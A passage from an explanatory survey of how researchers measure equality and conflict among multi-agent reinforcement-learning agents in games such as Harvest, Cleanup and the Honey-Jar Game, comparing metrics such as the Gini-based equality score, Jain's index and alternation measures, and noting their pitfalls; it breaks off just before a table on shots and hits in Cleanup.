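# Equality and Conflict Among Reinforcement-Learning Agents: How They Are Measured and Steered

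## Learning agents whose interests partly conflict

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn at the same time in a shared world, each from its own rewards. When their interests partly conflict, like those of fishing crews working the same waters, the group may end up equal or unequal, peaceful or violent, without having been trained for any of these outcomes. Researchers use such groups as simplified models of human problems like overfishing. The problem concerns engineers more directly, because artificial agents that share a resource can ruin it in the same way. Many experiments take place in small grid worlds where the agents collect apples.

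### From one learner to many

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives an observation and a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Its policy is the rule that turns its observations into its next action. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards over one episode, which is one play of the game from start to reset. Many algorithms also discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. With the common setting γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy or estimates how much reward each action will lead to, and the agent improves the network by trial and error over thousands of episodes.

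A Markov game extends this setup to N agents. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after all the agents act. Each agent i also has its own reward function, $r^i(s, a^1, \dots, a^N)$. Because this function depends on every agent's action, one agent's action can change another agent's reward.

Each agent usually sees only part of the state. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a widely used suite of more than 50 such games, in which the standard view is a window of 11 by 11 squares that covers nine rows ahead of the agent, one behind it, and five columns to either side. An agent can therefore take every apple in a patch without ever seeing the other agents that depended on it.

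The simplest way to train the agents is to give each one a single-agent algorithm that treats the others as part of the environment. Agents trained this way are called independent learners. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) describe this as a kind of bounded rationality in which no agent reasons about how the others learn, and their learning affects it only by gradually changing its own experience.

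Single-agent algorithms assume that the environment's rules stay fixed. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that treating other agents as part of the environment is correct when their policies are frozen, but incorrect during a training run in which all of them are changing. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), an agent's expected return can then change even when its own policy does not, because the others have updated theirs. The convergence guarantees of single-agent theory no longer hold in this setting. Independent learning is still a standard baseline. In *SocialJax*, a suite of nine games built for fast hardware, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) used an independent version of the common algorithm PPO because it is widely used and stable.

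A single agent's learning curve is therefore a poor guide to how the group is doing. Suppose two agents collect 10 apples each per episode early in training, and later one collects 16 and the other 2. The richer agent's curve has risen, but the group collects two fewer apples than before, and one agent gets nearly all of them. A falling curve can also be misread as a failure to learn. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) point out in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* that agents can keep getting more competent while their returns fall, because agents that harvest too well exhaust the resource they depend on.

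### Social dilemmas

Game theory has a compact description of partly conflicting interests. In a social dilemma each player gains by defecting, at least in some circumstances, though all do better if all cooperate. With two players and one choice each, four payoffs describe the situation:

- R, the reward for mutual cooperation
- P, the punishment for mutual defection
- S, the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector
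- T, the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator

The best-known case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, tell it with prison terms: two silent suspects serve one year each, two who testify against each other serve two years each, and a lone betrayer goes free while the other serves three. In points instead of years, with the row player's payoff first:

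| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

So R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4. Defecting pays one point more whatever the other player does, and two players who both follow that reasoning get 1 each where they could have had 3. Leibo and colleagues count a two-player game as a social dilemma when it satisfies four conditions:

1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection (3 > 1).
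2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats being exploited (3 > 0).
3. 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other (6 > 4).
4. Greed, T > R (4 > 3), or fear, P > S (1 > 0), or both.

Greed and fear here are names for payoff inequalities, not descriptions of an agent's inner life. Greed means that a player gains by defecting on someone who cooperates (T > R). Fear means that a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting too (P > S). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. The game of Chicken, with R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 0, has only greed. Stag Hunt, with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1, has only fear. Nobody in Stag Hunt gains by defecting on a partner who cooperates, so the only difficulty is being sure that the partner will. This matters for changing the outcome, because reassurance can help in Stag Hunt but does nothing against greed.

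Real conflicts rarely involve just one choice between cooperating and defecting. A sequential social dilemma is a Markov game in which cooperating and defecting are learned policies, each running over hundreds of steps. To check whether a game qualifies, a researcher classifies some policies as cooperative and others as defecting, plays them against each other, and tests the average returns against the same inequalities.

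Whether a game counts as a dilemma depends on which policies are classed as cooperative and which as defecting, so a study should report the sets it used. Leibo and colleagues classify policies by thresholds on a continuous measure, such as how often an agent fires at its rival, and leave those in the middle unclassified. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, instead force the behaviour by altering the environment, for example by barring some agents from picking apples where apples are sparse. Guo and colleagues use agents trained on a shared reward as cooperators and agents trained on individual rewards as defectors.

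Hughes and colleagues also extend the conditions to N players. Their printed version sometimes counts all cooperators and sometimes only the others. Here k counts only the other players who cooperate, and c(k) and d(k) are the payoffs to a cooperator and a defector. The conditions are c(N−1) > d(0) and c(N−1) > c(0), plus fear (d(k) > c(k) when k is small), greed (d(k) > c(k) when k is large), or both. For N = 2, these reduce to the inequalities above without 2R > T + S.

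### Gathering, Harvest and Cleanup

In Leibo and colleagues' game **Gathering**, two agents collect apples for a reward of 1 each, and a collected apple reappears after a set number of frames. Each agent can also fire a beam in a straight line. Two hits "tag" the other agent, which removes it from the game for a set number of frames. Neither agent receives a reward or penalty for a tag, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition while the other agent is gone. The experimenter can make apples scarcer by lengthening the time they take to reappear, and can make a tag more harmful to the tagged agent by lengthening its removal.

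In this game, greed is the gain from removing a peaceful rival, and fear is the danger of being peaceful when the rival is aggressive. Two aggressive agents tend to tag each other in turn, so each gets some time alone with the apples. An agent that never fires at an aggressive rival gets no such time.

**Harvest**, or the commons game, has more agents and a resource that can die. Again an apple is worth 1. Whether a picked apple grows back depends on how many apples remain within a radius of two squares, and a patch with none left stays bare until the episode ends. Anyone comparing results should know that the regrowth odds differ between versions of the game. The table gives the chance of regrowth per step:

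| Apples nearby | Perolat and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues | Agapiou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

As long as the neighbouring apples remain, the average number of steps before an apple regrows is one divided by its chance of regrowing at each step. With a single surviving apple nearby, this is 100 steps in the 2017 game, 200 in the 2018 game and 1,000 in Melting Pot 2.0. An episode of the 2017 game lasts 1,000 steps. Over that length, a careless harvest that leaves one apple would be a setback at the 2017 odds but close to permanent at the Melting Pot 2.0 odds.

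The dilemma is whether to take the last apple in a patch. An agent on its own has no reason to take it, except near the end of the episode. Agapiou and colleagues note that when other agents are present, an agent benefits from taking the apple before another does. This looks like fear, and Guo and colleagues do find fear when they measure the payoffs in their versions of Harvest, where an agent does better by cooperating if all the others cooperate, but better by defecting once some of them defect.

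**Cleanup** requires cooperators to do some work, rather than hold back as they do in Harvest. Apples grow in a field, more slowly as waste builds up in a separate river, and not at all above a certain level of waste. Hughes and colleagues start each episode just past that level, so no apples grow until an agent has cleaned the river. Cleaning earns no reward and takes the agent away from the apples. Guo and colleagues find greed in this game, since an agent does best in the field once enough others are cleaning (at least three, in their version).

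Two descriptions of Cleanup contain an error that could mislead anyone rebuilding it from the papers. The appendix by Hughes and colleagues gives the chance of a new apple as 0.125x, where x is the river's saturation with waste. Read literally, this makes apples more likely as the river gets dirtier, which contradicts their main text. Agapiou and colleagues make the same error in words, describing growth as "inversely related to the cleanliness" of the river, but then correctly say that heavy pollution stops growth.

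Agents can attack each other in both Harvest and Cleanup, but the effect of a hit depends on the version of the game. In Perolat and colleagues' Harvest, a hit gives the target a time-out, removing it for 25 steps. This doesn't directly change any agent's reward, but the target loses the apples it would have picked and the attacker loses the time it spent aiming. Melting Pot 2.0 also uses a time-out in Cleanup, lasting 50 steps. The 2018 versions of both games use a fine instead, which subtracts 1 from the attacker's reward and 50 from the target's. There is no penalty for a miss.

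The difference affects the measurements. A fine is subtracted from the returns, so one hit cancels the reward from fifty apples in any score based on returns. A fine also leaves the target in play, so a measure of peace that counts removed agents doesn't change, however many fines the agents impose.

### What "emergent" means

In the time-out versions of these games, the reward function depends only on apples. It has no term that compares agents' incomes or that rewards or penalizes attacks. Yet both the spread of incomes and the number of attacks change during training. Researchers call equality and conflict emergent because they are properties of the group that change as the policies change, although no agent's reward function includes them. Perolat and colleagues say that one such result "was not assumed".

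"Emergent" should not mean more than that. A designer put a beam into the game and chose how fast apples grow, and those choices can explain much of the result. When agents are fined for conflict, the fines lower their reward, so the level of conflict is emergent only in a weaker sense. If a designer rewards agents for keeping incomes close together, equality has become an objective.

Most earlier work on Markov games was prescriptive. Researchers asked, in the words of Leibo and colleagues, "what should each agent do?" and looked for algorithms with good guarantees. Leibo and colleagues take a descriptive approach, fixing a learning rule and studying the social effects that emerge. For this purpose, the shifting environment that independent learners face isn't a flaw, because people and animals also learn among other learners.

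However, if a group of Harvest agents sustains its apples by constantly shooting one another, that is a fact about those learners in that game, not a recommendation. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) want researchers to go further and steer the group towards a chosen outcome, though they test this only in Harvest. Steering still depends on descriptive work, because measuring an intervention's effect requires knowing what the agents do without it.

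### Four measurements in place of one score

A single agent's progress fits in one number, its return. Perolat and colleagues argued that no one number can track a group with mixed incentives, and proposed four social outcome metrics:

- efficiency, how much the group collects
- equality, one minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' returns
- sustainability, how late in the episode the rewards come
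- peace, the average number of agents still in play and not in a time-out

Evaluating a group of agents takes several metrics because a single score can hide high inequality, as *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) argues. For example, four agents with returns of 100, 60, 30 and 10 have the same total as four agents with 50 each. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own main score, the average return per agent, which would give no credit to agents that learned to take turns instead of locking each other out. Metrics can also move in opposite directions. In the original Harvest experiments, efficiency rose late in training while peace fell.

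Guo and colleagues instead add one count specific to each game, such as apples left unpicked in Harvest or river squares cleaned in Cleanup. These counts are easy to interpret but need the same care, because agents that pick nothing also leave plenty of apples.

Efficiency, also known as the utilitarian metric, is

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} R^i}{T}\right]$$

where $R^i$ is the return of agent i, T is the number of steps in the episode, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over episodes. Perolat and colleagues describe it in words as an average over players, but the formula divides by the number of steps. For the four agents above, in an episode of 1,000 steps, the formula gives 200/1,000 = 0.2, while the average over players is 50. Hughes and colleagues repeat both the words and the formula. Before comparing efficiency figures from two papers, it is worth checking which quantity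 each one plotted.

Sustainability is

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t^i\right], \qquad t^i = \mathbb{E}\left[t \mid r^i_t > 0\right]$$

where $t^i$ is the average step at which agent i receives a positive reward. An agent that eats at steps 100, 200 and 300 has $t^i$ = 200, one that eats at steps 100, 500 and 900 has $t^i$ = 500, and the two together give S = 350. Harvesting at an even rate through a 1,000-step episode gives about 500. A much lower value means that the apples ran out early, or at least that the agents stopped finding them.

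The scale of S depends on the length of the episode, so values from episodes of different lengths are not comparable. An agent that collects nothing has no $t^i$, so the analyst has to decide how to treat it. The formula also gives every agent equal weight, however little it collected. If one agent strips the map of 300 apples at an average step of 250 and another finds a single apple at step 950, then S = 600. This looks better than an even harvest, although the apples were collected, on average, at about step 252. Plotting the average over apples next to S would expose the problem.

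## Measuring how equally rewards are shared

An equality score depends on what researchers count, over what period, among which agents, and with which formula. The formula is the easiest of these to look up in a paper, but the other three can change the score just as much.

### What to count, when, and among whom

Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*, split the problem of fairness into choosing a quantity to equalise and choosing a formula for how equal it is. One of their examples shows how much the result depends on the quantity. Several users share a network path, and each has a limit on unacknowledged packets. In the model, all users have the same response time, but a user with three times the limit gets three times the throughput. If a quarter of the users have the higher limit, the paper's index, which equals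 1 when all shares are equal, is 1 for response time and 0.75 for throughput.

In the apple games, an analyst can measure how equally agents share reward, apples, work or access. Reward differs from the number of apples eaten in versions with fines. Access means the opportunity to use a resource, measured for example by how often an agent has a patch to itself. In Cleanup, *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* applies one formula to both reward and labour. If four agents eat 50 apples each but one of them does all the cleaning, their rewards are perfectly equal even though their work is as unequal as it can be.

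Measured equality depends on the period over which rewards are summed, because unequal episodes can add up to equal totals. If two agents take turns winning 100 apples, each episode is as unequal as possible, but the agents' totals are equal over any two consecutive episodes.

Deciding which agents to include can also be difficult. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. Total reward in these runs was very high because one fewer agent was depleting the patches. The study left such runs out of its main results, as Hughes and colleagues had done before. That makes sense for studying how competent harvesters behave, but it also removes some very unequal runs. An average equality score should therefore be reported with the number of runs left out.

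### The Gini-based equality metric

The usual formula in this field comes from Perolat and colleagues:

$$E = 1 - G, \qquad G = \frac{1}{2NR}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left|R^j - R^i\right|$$

Here R is the total of all the agents' returns, and G is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The double sum includes every pair of agents in both orders, so it counts each gap twice.

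If four agents have returns of 10, 10, 10 and 70, three of the six pairs differ by 60 and the other three are equal, so the double sum is 2 × 3 × 60 = 360. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 100 = 800, so the Gini coefficient is 360/800 = 0.45 and E = 0.55.

With non-negative returns, the lowest possible value of E is 1/N, which occurs when one agent collects the total return R. That agent's return differs by R from the return of each of the other N − 1 agents, so the double sum is 2(N − 1)R, the Gini coefficient is (N − 1)/N, and E = 1/N. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* gives the value for a monopoly as E = 0, which the formula cannot produce.

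This makes groups of different sizes hard to compare. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) notes that a Gini coefficient of 0.5 is complete inequality in its two-player game. In a group of ten, 0.5 could mean that five agents share everything equally and five get nothing. In general, if k of N agents share everything equally, E = k/N.

An analyst can stretch the scale so that a monopoly always scores 0:

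$$E' = \frac{E - 1/N}{1 - 1/N}$$

For the four agents above, E' = 0.40. But the correction makes E' change with group size even when the distribution stays the same. If two copies of that group are combined, so that six agents have 10 and two have 70, E is still 0.55 but E' rises to 0.49. It is safest to keep N the same in all conditions of an experiment. Where that isn't possible, the report should give N next to E.

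### Jain's index and the min-max ratio

The index that Jain, Chiu and Hawe proposed is

$$J = \frac{(R^1 + \dots + R^N)^2}{N\left[(R^1)^2 + \dots + (R^N)^2\right]}$$

For returns of 10, 10, 10 and 70, Jain's index J is 100²/(4 × 5,200) = 0.48. It also equals 1/(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the returns divided by their mean. Like E, J runs from 1/N to 1 and equals k/N when k agents share everything equally. If 10 people out of 100 get two dollars each and the rest get nothing, J = 0.10.

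Jain and colleagues rejected the variance as a fairness measure because it depends on the unit of measurement; switching from dollars to cents multiplies it by 10,000. They also rejected the min-max ratio, the smallest share divided by the largest, because it depends only on the two extremes. Shares of 1, 3 and 5 give a ratio of 0.2, and so do shares of 1, 4 and 5. For the four agents above, the ratio is 10/70, or about 0.14.

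*The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem with the min-max ratio. If one agent gets nothing, the ratio is 0 however evenly the others share, so some studies compute it only over agents with a positive count. This leaves out the agent that got nothing, so returns of 50, 50 and 0 score a perfect 1.

| Returns | E | Jain's index | Min-max ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
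| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12, 12, 12, 64 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| 5, 5, 45, 45 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 10, 10, 10, 70 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| 0, 0, 0, 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The second and third rows show that E and Jain's index can rank the same groups differently by equality. Jain's index squares the returns, so a single very rich agent lowers it more than two moderately rich ones do. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) reports both, which takes almost no extra work. Researchers who report only one should choose it before seeing the results.

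All these indices measure only how rewards are distributed. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) distinguishes them from welfare functions, which combine the total reward and its distribution in one number and are often used as training objectives.

### Negative returns and empty totals

E and Jain's index assume that no return is negative, but fines can make returns negative. Suppose four agents collect 20 apples each and one of them fines another once, which subtracts 1 from its own return and 50 from the target's. The returns are then 19, −30, 20 and 20. The gaps between them are no larger than in many ordinary runs, but the total has shrunk to 29, so E is −0.30. If all returns are negative and unequal, E exceeds 1. For example, two agents with returns of −10 and −30 give an E of 1.25.

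Adding a constant to every return makes them all positive, but E then depends on the constant. Adding 100 to each of the returns 10, 10, 10 and 70 raises E from 0.55 to 0.91. It is better to compute E on the apples alone and report the fines separately. In the example with fines, E is then 1. If the combined reward matters, the average gap between two agents' returns works whether returns are positive or negative. It is measured in units of reward and is about 25 in the example with fines.

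Jain's index has a subtler problem with negative returns, because squaring removes the sign. *FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) uses the index to look for unfair episodes, which it defines as those scoring 0.80 or lower. One of its environments is a pursuit game where each of three predators loses reward in proportion to its distance from the prey. Three predators that stay close and finish with −1, −1 and −5 would score 0.60 and fail the test. Three that stay far from the prey and finish with −101, −101 and −105 would score almost exactly 1 and pass, although the gaps between them are the same.

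If a group ruins its resource and nobody collects anything, the Gini coefficient is 0/0. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) avoids dividing by zero by adding a small constant to the denominator, which makes the coefficient 0 and so counts the ruined group as perfectly equal. If one agent then finds a single apple, E falls from 1 to about 1/N. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, found the lowest Gini coefficients among human players after a collapse. Some studies leave out episodes in which the total reward is near zero, but this removes the group's worst failures from the average.

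Either way, E should be reported alongside the total reward. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), for instance, plots the Gini coefficient beside the number of apples eaten in Harvest and Cleanup. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* also multiplies the total reward by E, as an alternative to dropping the runs with a failed learner. If four agents collect 30 apples each and a fifth collects none, the product is 120 × 0.8 = 96. If five agents collect 20 each, it is 100 × 1 = 100, so the second group ranks higher despite collecting fewer apples. The product is useful for ranking, but 200 apples at E = 0.5 and 100 apples at E = 1 both give 100, so the total and E should still be reported separately.

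### Averages over many episodes

Researchers usually evaluate a trained group over many episodes, and they can average either before or after computing E. Suppose two agents play ten episodes, and the winner of each takes 100 apples.

| | Average of the ten E values | E of the summed returns |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent wins every time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each agent wins five times | 0.5 | 1 |

The average of the ten E values is the same in both rows, so it doesn't show whether one agent always wins. E of the summed returns separates the two cases, but it gives a perfect score to a group that never had an equal episode. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines fairness on expected returns, which means averaging the returns before measuring fairness. Reporting both numbers solves the problem because their difference indicates how much the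 winners rotate.

Summing an agent's rewards is only valid within one trained group, because agent 1 in one training run and agent 1 in another are different learners with the same label. If agent 1 monopolises the apples in half the runs and agent 2 does so in the other half, summing across runs would make the rewards look equally shared even though one agent monopolised the apples in every run.

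*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) computes E on cumulative scores and then repeats the comparison with two other measures. The first is the raw Gini coefficient of the same scores, which equals 1 − E and so necessarily gives the same ranking of the conditions by equality. The second averages the Gini coefficient over separate games, leaving out those with a total near zero, and is a real check because it could have ranked the conditions differently.

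Agents that share rewards fairly on average can still have very unfair single episodes. Wang and Xie tested trained groups of three agents in a navigation game, a foraging game and the pursuit game, with a budget of 18,000 episodes per test. Random testing found between about 84 unfair episodes (0.5% of the budget) in navigation and about 4,700 (26%) in foraging. These rates can't be compared between games because Wang and Xie set each game's threshold for unfairness based on how the trained agents usually behaved in that game. In foraging they chose 0.67, the score when two agents share everything and the third gets nothing. A study that counts unfair episodes should state its threshold and the reason for it.

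### The order of the wins

Two agents can receive equal totals even if one waits much longer than the other. Suppose agents A and B compete six times for something only one can have. The winners are ABABAB in one group and AAABBB in another. In each group, both agents win three times, so E, Jain's index and the min-max ratio are all 1. But in the second group, B gets nothing for the first half of the run, which matters if the prize is food or a turn on a single-lane bridge.

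*Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) takes perfect alternation as the ideal, where each of the n agents is the only winner exactly once in every n consecutive episodes. For two agents, the sequence of wins ABABAB meets this condition, but AAABBB doesn't. An agent therefore always waits n − 1 episodes between wins.

To measure how close a group comes, they propose Rotational Periodicity, which gives each agent two scores and averages them:

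- The rhythm score compares the agent's mean wait with the ideal n − 1, dividing the smaller of the two by the larger.
- The frequency score compares the agent's number of wins with its equal share. It is 1 minus the relative deviation, and 0 for an agent with at least twice its share.

Waits before the first win and after the last one also count. The measure is fast to compute, but its rhythm score, despite the name, barely reflects the order of wins. In AAABBB, A's waits are 0, 0 and 3 episodes. Their mean is 1, exactly the ideal for two agents, and the same holds for B. AAABBB therefore gets a perfect 1, as does ABABAB. An agent that wins t out of ν episodes waits through the other ν − t regardless of order, so its mean wait depends almost entirely on how often it wins. A thousand wins by A followed by a thousand by B would also score 1. The longest wait would distinguish AAABBB from ABABAB,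 since it is 3 episodes in the first and 1 in the second.

The alternation metrics in *The Coordination Gap* do register the order. They slide a window of n episodes along the sequence, score each window and average the scores. The main one, CALT, scores a window as

$$\beta = \left(\frac{f}{\tau}\right)^2 \cdot \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}(n - Y_\ell)}{n(n-1)}$$

where f is the number of different agents that reach the prize during the window, τ is the total number of arrivals, and $Y_\ell$ is the number of agents that arrive in episode ℓ. If exactly one agent arrives each time, the second factor is 1 and the score is the squared share of agents that got a turn. Ties lower it. The windows of AAABBB are AA, AA, AB, BB and BB, which score 0.25, 0.25, 1, 0.25 and 0.25. CALT is their average, 0.40, while ABABAB gets 1.

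### The Honey-Jar Game

Papadopoulos and colleagues tried these metrics on groups of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 10 learning agents in the Honey-Jar Game. In each episode the agents start a few steps from a jar, and at each time step an agent either moves closer or stays put. An agent that arrives alone gets 100. If several but not all arrive together, each gets 100/n. If all arrive together, nobody gets anything. The group does best when the agents take turns.

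The agents were independent Q-learners, which estimate how much reward each action will bring in each situation. They stored these estimates in a lookup table instead of a neural network, and trained for between 1,000 (two agents) and 385,281 episodes (ten agents). For comparison, Papadopoulos and colleagues also ran agents that moved at random. Efficiency in the table is the share of the maximum possible reward that the group collected.

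| Agents | Reward fairness, learned | CALT, learned | CALT, random | Efficiency, learned | Efficiency, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

With three or more agents, reward fairness was above 0.92, yet the agents took turns less well than random ones. They rarely won alone and got most of their reward from ties, which pay every agent that arrives the same amount, so their totals were nearly equal. With two agents, ties don't pay, and one agent took over the jar, which the reward fairness score did reflect.

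The two papers define "reward fairness" differently. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* divides the average return by the largest, while *The Coordination Gap* divides the smallest positive return by the largest. For returns of 10, 10, 10 and 70, the first measure is 0.36 and the second is 0.14.

Papadopoulos and colleagues say that traditional metrics do not reveal the failure. That is true of reward fairness in the larger groups, but not of efficiency, which was below the random level in every row. The comparison with random play reveals the failure. Random agents also reached a reward fairness of 0.97 in groups of three, because luck evens out over 10,000 episodes. Chance alone may therefore explain a high equality score over a long run, so the score of random agents should always be reported with it.

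The experiment is limited as evidence about learning agents because it covers one game and two random seeds, and nearly all of its learners used tables. *The Coordination Gap* also tested a neural-network learner in a group of three, which did no better (a CALT of 0.126, against 0.134 for the table-based learner). Letting the agents remember who won the previous episode didn't raise any group to the random level either.

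Training time may matter more, at least for two agents. In *Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners* (2019), two Q-learners played a related game with one simultaneous choice per round. They could learn to take turns if the discount factor was high, the learning rate was low and training lasted more than 100,000 episodes. Making the agents averse to losses sped this up. The two-agent Honey-Jar group trained for only 1,000 episodes, in a game with several steps per episode, so it might learn to take turns with longer training. The point about measurement would still hold, because it depends only on the sequence of winners.

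### Equal returns among unequal agents

Equal returns may not be fair when agents differ in ability or in what they are entitled to. Jain and colleagues give the example of two customers, one of whom pays twice as much as the other. They suggest dividing each customer's share by that customer's entitlement before computing the index. Giving two thirds to the customer who pays more then scores 1, and an even split scores 0.9. Without the division, the scores are reversed. The analyst has to state what each agent's fair share is, because the formula does not determine it.

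Each agent's reward can be compared with what it could earn alone. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* computes each player's best possible score in a version of the game without any interaction, then checks whether both players score at least that much. This comparison distinguishes an agent that earns less than its partner but more than it could alone from one that its partner has made poorer. Rescaling rewards during training to make agents with different payoffs comparable is a separate intervention.

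Differences in ability also raise the question of whether to compare individuals or groups. Suppose two agents are fast and two are slow.

| Fast agents | Slow agents | Average, fast | Average, slow | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 10 | 70, 10 | 40 | 40 | 0.63 |
| 50, 50 | 40, 40 | 50 | 40 | 0.94 |

In the top row, individual rewards are very unequal, but the inequality is unrelated to slowness. In the bottom row, E is close to 1, yet every slow agent earns less than every fast one. A study therefore needs E to detect the inequality in the top row and group averages to detect the slow agents' disadvantage in the bottom row.

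*Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts three comparisons between groups from research on discrimination by algorithms. Its agents grow and eat red or blue berries. Each agent prefers one colour, and half can move only every second turn.

- Demographic parity requires slow and fast agents to have the same expected reward.
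- Conditional statistical parity requires the same among agents that prefer the same berry.
- Counterfactual fairness requires that an agent's expected reward stay the same if its speed changes.

The test for counterfactual fairness compares episodes in which all agents are fast with episodes in which all are slow. This isolates the effect of speed on the whole population, but it doesn't show what happens to one slow agent among fast rivals, which is the more natural worry in a competitive game.

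Their formulas also show how easily individual and group equality get mixed up. The measure of demographic disparity adds the signed differences between slow and fast agents, so for the top row of the table it is (70 − 70) + (70 − 10) + (10 − 70) + (10 − 10) = 0. The training penalty adds the absolute differences between the same pairs, which gives 120. Training with this penalty therefore also pushes individual returns together, even when the groups are already equal.

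The gap between groups can shrink even when the disadvantaged group is worse off. In the training setting with the lowest demographic disparity, the fast agents earned 56% less reward than under ordinary training, and the slow agents earned 53% less. La Malfa and colleagues report these losses next to the disparity because the result would otherwise look like a gain for the slow agents.

### Which measure to report

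For most studies of similar agents, E on the returns is a sensible default, because so many earlier results use it. It should come with the number of agents, the total reward and the score of random agents. Some questions need something else:

| Question | Measure | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the same agent always win? | Average E per episode, and E of the summed returns | Each agent's share of the wins |
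| Does anyone wait too long? | CALT or the longest wait | The same measure for random agents |
| Do fines or costs make returns negative? | E on apples, and the average gap in reward | Fines given and received by each agent |
| Does anyone end up with nothing? | The smallest return | The number of agents with zero |
| Does a handicap lower an agent's reward? | Average return of each group | E within each group, and both groups' returns before the intervention |
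| Do some agents do all the work? | E on labour | E on reward |

With a dozen agents or fewer, the sorted list of returns is short enough to publish for every run. Readers can use it to compute whichever index they prefer and to see whether an E of 0.55 comes from one agent with a high return or from several with low returns.

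## Measuring how much agents fight

Researchers have to define conflict for each environment, whereas an equality formula carries over between games because every game gives each agent a return. In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues count shots. Their other game, Wolfpack, has no weapon. Two wolves chase prey, and a capture earns a larger reward if both are close by, so defecting means hunting alone. They measure defection as 2 minus the average number of wolves at a capture. The result is 0 if the wolves always hunt together and 1 if they never do. In Coins, two agents collect coins of two colours, and an agent loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. For this game, *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of collected coins that match the collecting agent's colour.

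"Conflict" can also mean clashing incentives, hostile acts, or damage. Two agents beside a single apple have clashing incentives because only one can eat it. If one fires a beam at the other, it commits a hostile act, and if the beam removes the other from play for 25 steps, it does damage. Each needs its own measure, because agents with clashing incentives may never fire, and a shot may miss.

### Shots and hits

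Leibo and colleagues measure hostile acts by the beam-use rate, the number of beam actions divided by the time during which both agents are in play. If two agents fire 60 times in 1,000 steps, and at least one is out of play for 400 of them, the rate is 60/600 = 0.10. Dividing by the whole episode would give 0.06, which understates the aggression because every successful attack leaves less time for fighting. In larger groups, a natural equivalent is to divide by the total number of steps that all the agents spend in play.

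Agents fire some shots only because they are exploring during training. In Gathering and the 2017 version of Harvest, agents choose a random action with a probability that falls from 1 to 0.1. The beam is one of eight actions, so exploration alone makes an agent fire on 12.5% of steps at first and 1.25% later. Aggression is therefore best measured with exploration switched off. Perolat and colleagues found that peace rose early in training and attributed this to agents learning that tagging brought them nothing, but the decline in exploration could explain part of the rise.

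Counting hits as well as shots shows how often attacks succeed. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a two-player version of Cleanup on a small grid. The paper introduces an agent that takes its partner's likely reward into account. One version always cooperates, and another switches to a hostile policy when its partner's behaviour harms it too much. The table gives totals over training, averaged over five runs.

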